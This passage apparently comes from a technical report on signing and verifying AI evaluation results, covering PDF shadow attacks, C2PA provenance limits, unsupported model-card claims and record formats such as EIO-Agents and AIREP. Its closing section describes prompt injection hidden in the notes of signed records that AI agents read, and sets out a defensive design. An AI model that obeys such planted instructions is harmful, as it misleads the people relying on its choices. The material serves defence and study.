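The signed stretches then start at the first byte and end at the last. The viewer treats everything in the gap between them as the signature, so an attacker has nowhere to put unsigned content. However, when several people sign a contract, each new signature adds to the file, so only the last one covers all of it. The viewer has to show that the earlier signatures are valid for earlier versions.

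The makers fixed these flaws in later versions without adopting that rule, which would have caused warnings about legitimate additions such as a second signature. Instead, they programmed their viewers to check for lists of dangerous additions. *Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) showed how to get around these lists by preparing the document before anyone signs it. For example, an employee drafting a contract could hide a second version of the text in the file. After a manager reads the visible version and signs, the employee makes an apparently harmless addition that reveals the hidden version, and the signature remains valid.

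Sixteen of 29 viewers accepted the changed document without an extra warning. Ten more showed the same warning for this attack as for an ordinary second signature, so users could not tell the two apart. The makers had fixed 15 of these 26 viewers by 7 December 2020. Adobe's fix compares the document with and without the additions. LibreOffice now reports a document as only partly signed if anything follows the signature, and the researchers' *Evaluation Summary* lists 6.4.7 and 7.0.2 as its fixed versions. The only three viewers to resist every attack were Mac programs that treated any addition as invalidating the signature.

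An outside evaluator who signs a report that a developer's staff drafted is in the same position as the manager. Before signing, the evaluator can either create the final PDF itself from text it has read or scan the staff's file for hidden content. Mainka and colleagues published PDF-Detector, a tool for such scans.

A separate signature over the entire file, like the one OMS provides for models, would also stop the 2019 attacks and the shadow attacks, because any addition changes the digest. But PDF viewers do not check such a signature, so readers would have to check it themselves before opening the report.

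### What a badge does and does not mean

Hugging Face gives a score its "verified" badge if the test ran on Hugging Face's servers with a particular framework, while EvalEval's checkmark shows who submitted the score. Neither mark means that the model is good or that the benchmark measures what a buyer cares about. Specialists can misread such labels too, as when reports overstated the SLSA level of TanStack's malicious packages.

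C2PA labels on photographs and videos create similar misunderstandings. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the only security claims in the C2PA specifications are that software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. Somebody could change an excluded range of the file without detection. C2PA's advocates and promotional materials have sometimes implied that it does more than it can.

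*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that newsrooms ask separately whether someone altered a video, where this version came from, and whether the people in it agreed to its use. A valid C2PA record can help establish who handled the file, but it cannot establish that the event in the video took place. The paper also recommends matching the action to the strength of the evidence. For example, an AI-image detector's score might justify a closer look but not a public accusation.

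A missing label is even easier to misread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove C2PA credentials, and calls the credentials "silent when absent". The amount that a missing label reveals depends on how common labels are. Suppose a fraction s of genuine pictures receive a credential, a fraction D of those credentials survive until someone checks, and forgers cannot get credentials at all. A missing credential then multiplies the odds that a picture is a forgery by:

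1 / (1 − sD)

If 10% of genuine pictures receive credentials and 20% of those credentials survive, a missing credential raises the odds that a picture is fake by a factor of only 1.02. If every genuine picture receives credentials and 90% survive, the factor is 10. Forgers can sometimes get credentials too, as the Nikon case shows, which makes a missing credential even less informative.

How much a missing signature reveals depends on whether the issuer or publisher normally signs. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) notes that most certificates people exchange today are unsigned, so a missing signature on one is weak evidence of forgery. A missing signature on a model from an unknown publisher also reveals very little. But NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, so a user who finds an unsigned one there should stop and investigate. Readers need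 to know which signers sign everything, and a verification policy can record this.

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) describes an experiment on how people interpret provenance labels. Participants in the US and UK judged images and videos in a mock Twitter-like feed, first without provenance information and then with it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different designs for displaying the information. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones reduces the effect of differences between people. But because everyone saw the plain feed first, practice or tiredness could also have changed the answers. Comparisons between the randomly assigned designs do not have this problem.

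A hub could test its badges in a similar way before launching them. It could show people scores with and without a badge, in random order, and ask whether the number is correct, who ran the test, and whether the model is suitable for a particular job. If seeing the badge made people more confident that the model was suitable, they would be reading too much into the badge. Their answers about scores without a badge would show whether they treated a missing badge as a sign of cheating.

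### Signing claims that lack support

Many of the claims developers might sign have little evidence behind them. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment in 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a project that tests language models, and rated each claim on a three-point scale.

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
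|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The interval for the first figure runs from 33.5% to 42.8% and, judging by its width, appears to be a 95% interval. It accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for disagreement over what counts as good support. A stricter or more lenient rater could get a noticeably different result.

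If the publishers had signed all these documents, the signatures would have authenticated the roughly 255 claims without good support along with the rest. A valid signature on a model card might even lead a reader to trust an unsupported safety claim more. A single badge for the whole document doesn't show which claims have evidence, so publishers could reduce this risk by attaching the digest of the relevant test logs to each claim and marking claims that have no evidence.

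### Three proposals for making the meaning explicit

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards show whether the developer or an outsider reported a score and whether anyone else has reported a result for the same model and benchmark. In their collection, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. The cards also identify the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring method, and they have separate views for researchers and policy readers. A card for Alder Lab's record would show that an outside evaluator had reported the 83.4% and that no second lab had checked it.

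*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) specifies what evidence can justify a decision about an AI agent. It distinguishes evidence of what the agent did from evidence of what someone told it or what a judge thinks happened. For instance, a malicious message in the log shows that someone tried to attack the agent, but not that the agent obeyed. Showing that it obeyed requires evidence of an action, such as a tool call.

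The specification lists 110 combinations of evidence type and source. Only 11 can show an agent's behaviour on their own, and three more can do so if the record also includes the matching tool call. EIO-Agents treats a claim as proven only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Ordinary code or an identified person decided it, not a language model.
2. It cites precisely located evidence of what the agent did.
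3. The evidence shows exactly the behaviour in question. If it shows only something narrower, the behaviour has to recur in every repeat test.

The final recommendation is PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. A proven failure or a use the company has prohibited can lead to BLOCK. A language model's opinion alone can lead only to REVIEW, even if several models agree. Bousetouane accepts that some harms, such as an invented medical fact, may be detectable only by a judge that understands the text. In that case, REVIEW holds back the release until a person decides.

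*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes signed records of individual decisions made while an AI system is running. It distinguishes four events: a decision, the delivery of an instruction, an attempted action and the action's observed effect. A signed order to stop an agent does not show that the agent received it, and a record of receipt does not show that the agent stopped.

AIREP's software checks how the records fit together and gives each check one of five results: satisfied, failure, missing, not evaluated or indeterminate. If any check fails, the whole set fails. Abak's rule is that "an unevaluated prerequisite is never a pass", so if no check fails but any is missing, not evaluated or indeterminate, the overall result is "incomplete".

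AIREP's rule would also help with model evaluations. Suppose a hospital requires an accuracy test, a safety test and a repeat by a second lab, but has only Alder Lab's accuracy score. A page with one green tick might look reassuring. Under the rule, the page would show one requirement met, two missing and an overall result of "incomplete".

| Proposal | Question it helps answer | Treatment of missing information | Testing so far |
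|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Where did this score come from, and can I compare it with others? | Flags missing settings and documentation | A working service covers thousands of models and 635 benchmarks |
| EIO-Agents | Does the evidence justify releasing this agent? | Never counts an unknown result as a pass | An open-source implementation has processed reference runs |
| AIREP | What do the records establish about this decision and its effects? | Gives an overall result of "incomplete", unless another check has failed | An experimental beta has passed its developers' tests, including trials with synthetic data |

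Evaluation Cards have had the largest trial. Reuel and colleagues based the design on 52 papers and interviews with practitioners, then applied it to existing results. The trial shows that software can build the cards at scale, but that the underlying data is poor. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. This figure measures gaps in reporting, not whether readers make better decisions with the cards.

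EIO-Agents is an open specification that no standards body has adopted. Bousetouane stresses that "proven" means proven under the specification's rules, since the code or the log could be wrong. AIREP has independent implementations of its record writer and its record reader, but they use different versions of the format, so they do not show that one organisation can read another's records. Each AIREP record has a signed field stating what the record does not cover, but a dishonest producer can fill that in falsely.

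An evaluator could use EIO-Agents' rules to decide what its evidence supports and AIREP's results to show which checks are missing. A hub could display both on an Evaluation Card. Evaluation Cards seem the easiest to adopt first because they use data that people already publish.

### Language models as readers

A company might have an AI agent collect signed records about several models and choose one. These records often contain free text, such as notes on the test settings, where an attacker could hide instructions to the agent. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*.

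A valid signature shows who signed a record, not whether instructions in its text are safe to follow. Someone else may have written some of that text. Alder Lab's raw logs, for example, contain all of the tested model's answers, and its record might quote the developer's description of the model. The lab's signature or a signed digest would authenticate these passages along with the lab's own. A dishonest evaluator could also write unsafe instructions itself.

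A similar confusion between content and commands has occurred in ordinary software. GnuPG, the most widely used OpenPGP program, reports the result of a signature check as lines of text. Some email programs read these lines from the same channel as GnuPG's log messages, which could include a file name chosen by the sender. Müller and colleagues found that a sender could word the file name to pass for GnuPG's report of a valid signature. They could fake results in three products, even for a message with no signature. The attack needed a logging option that was off by default, although many experts turned it on.

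The flaw, CVE-2018-12020, affected GnuPG versions before 2.2.8. Müller and colleagues recommended that GnuPG neutralise special characters in text from outside, and that email programs use separate channels for results and log messages. These remedies are harder to apply to a language model, which usually receives its instructions and the document as one sequence of text. An ordinary sentence can work as an instruction, so there is no short list of special characters to neutralise.

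A safer design keeps the model out of the decision:

1. The verifier checks the signature and extracts *typed fields*, which can hold only a particular kind of value, such as a number, a date, a digest or a predicate type from a fixed list.
2. Ordinary code compares those fields with the verification policy and decides whether to accept the record.
3. A language model may then read the notes and refer the record to a person, but it cannot approve a record that the code rejected.

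If hidden instructions fool the model in step three, it might not raise a concern when it should, which leaves the code's decision in place, or it might raise a false one, which wastes someone's time. The model should have no access to passwords or to tools that can change other systems while it reads, because hidden instructions could otherwise lead it to do damage beyond a wrong decision.

In EIO-Agents, text from a user or a retrieved document can show that an instruction existed, but never that an agent acted on it, and a language model cannot revisit a question that code has already decided. AIREP allows extra fields only in a designated section. If the software cannot check these fields, it marks them "not evaluated", and they cannot raise the level of assurance.

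Software that applies fixed rules can miss important information in the notes. If Alder Lab wrote there that its grading program had accepted some wrong answers, the software would still treat the score of 83.4% as valid. Evaluators should therefore put known faults, withdrawals and missing tests in typed fields that the software can act on. For a decision with serious consequences, a person should also read the notes.
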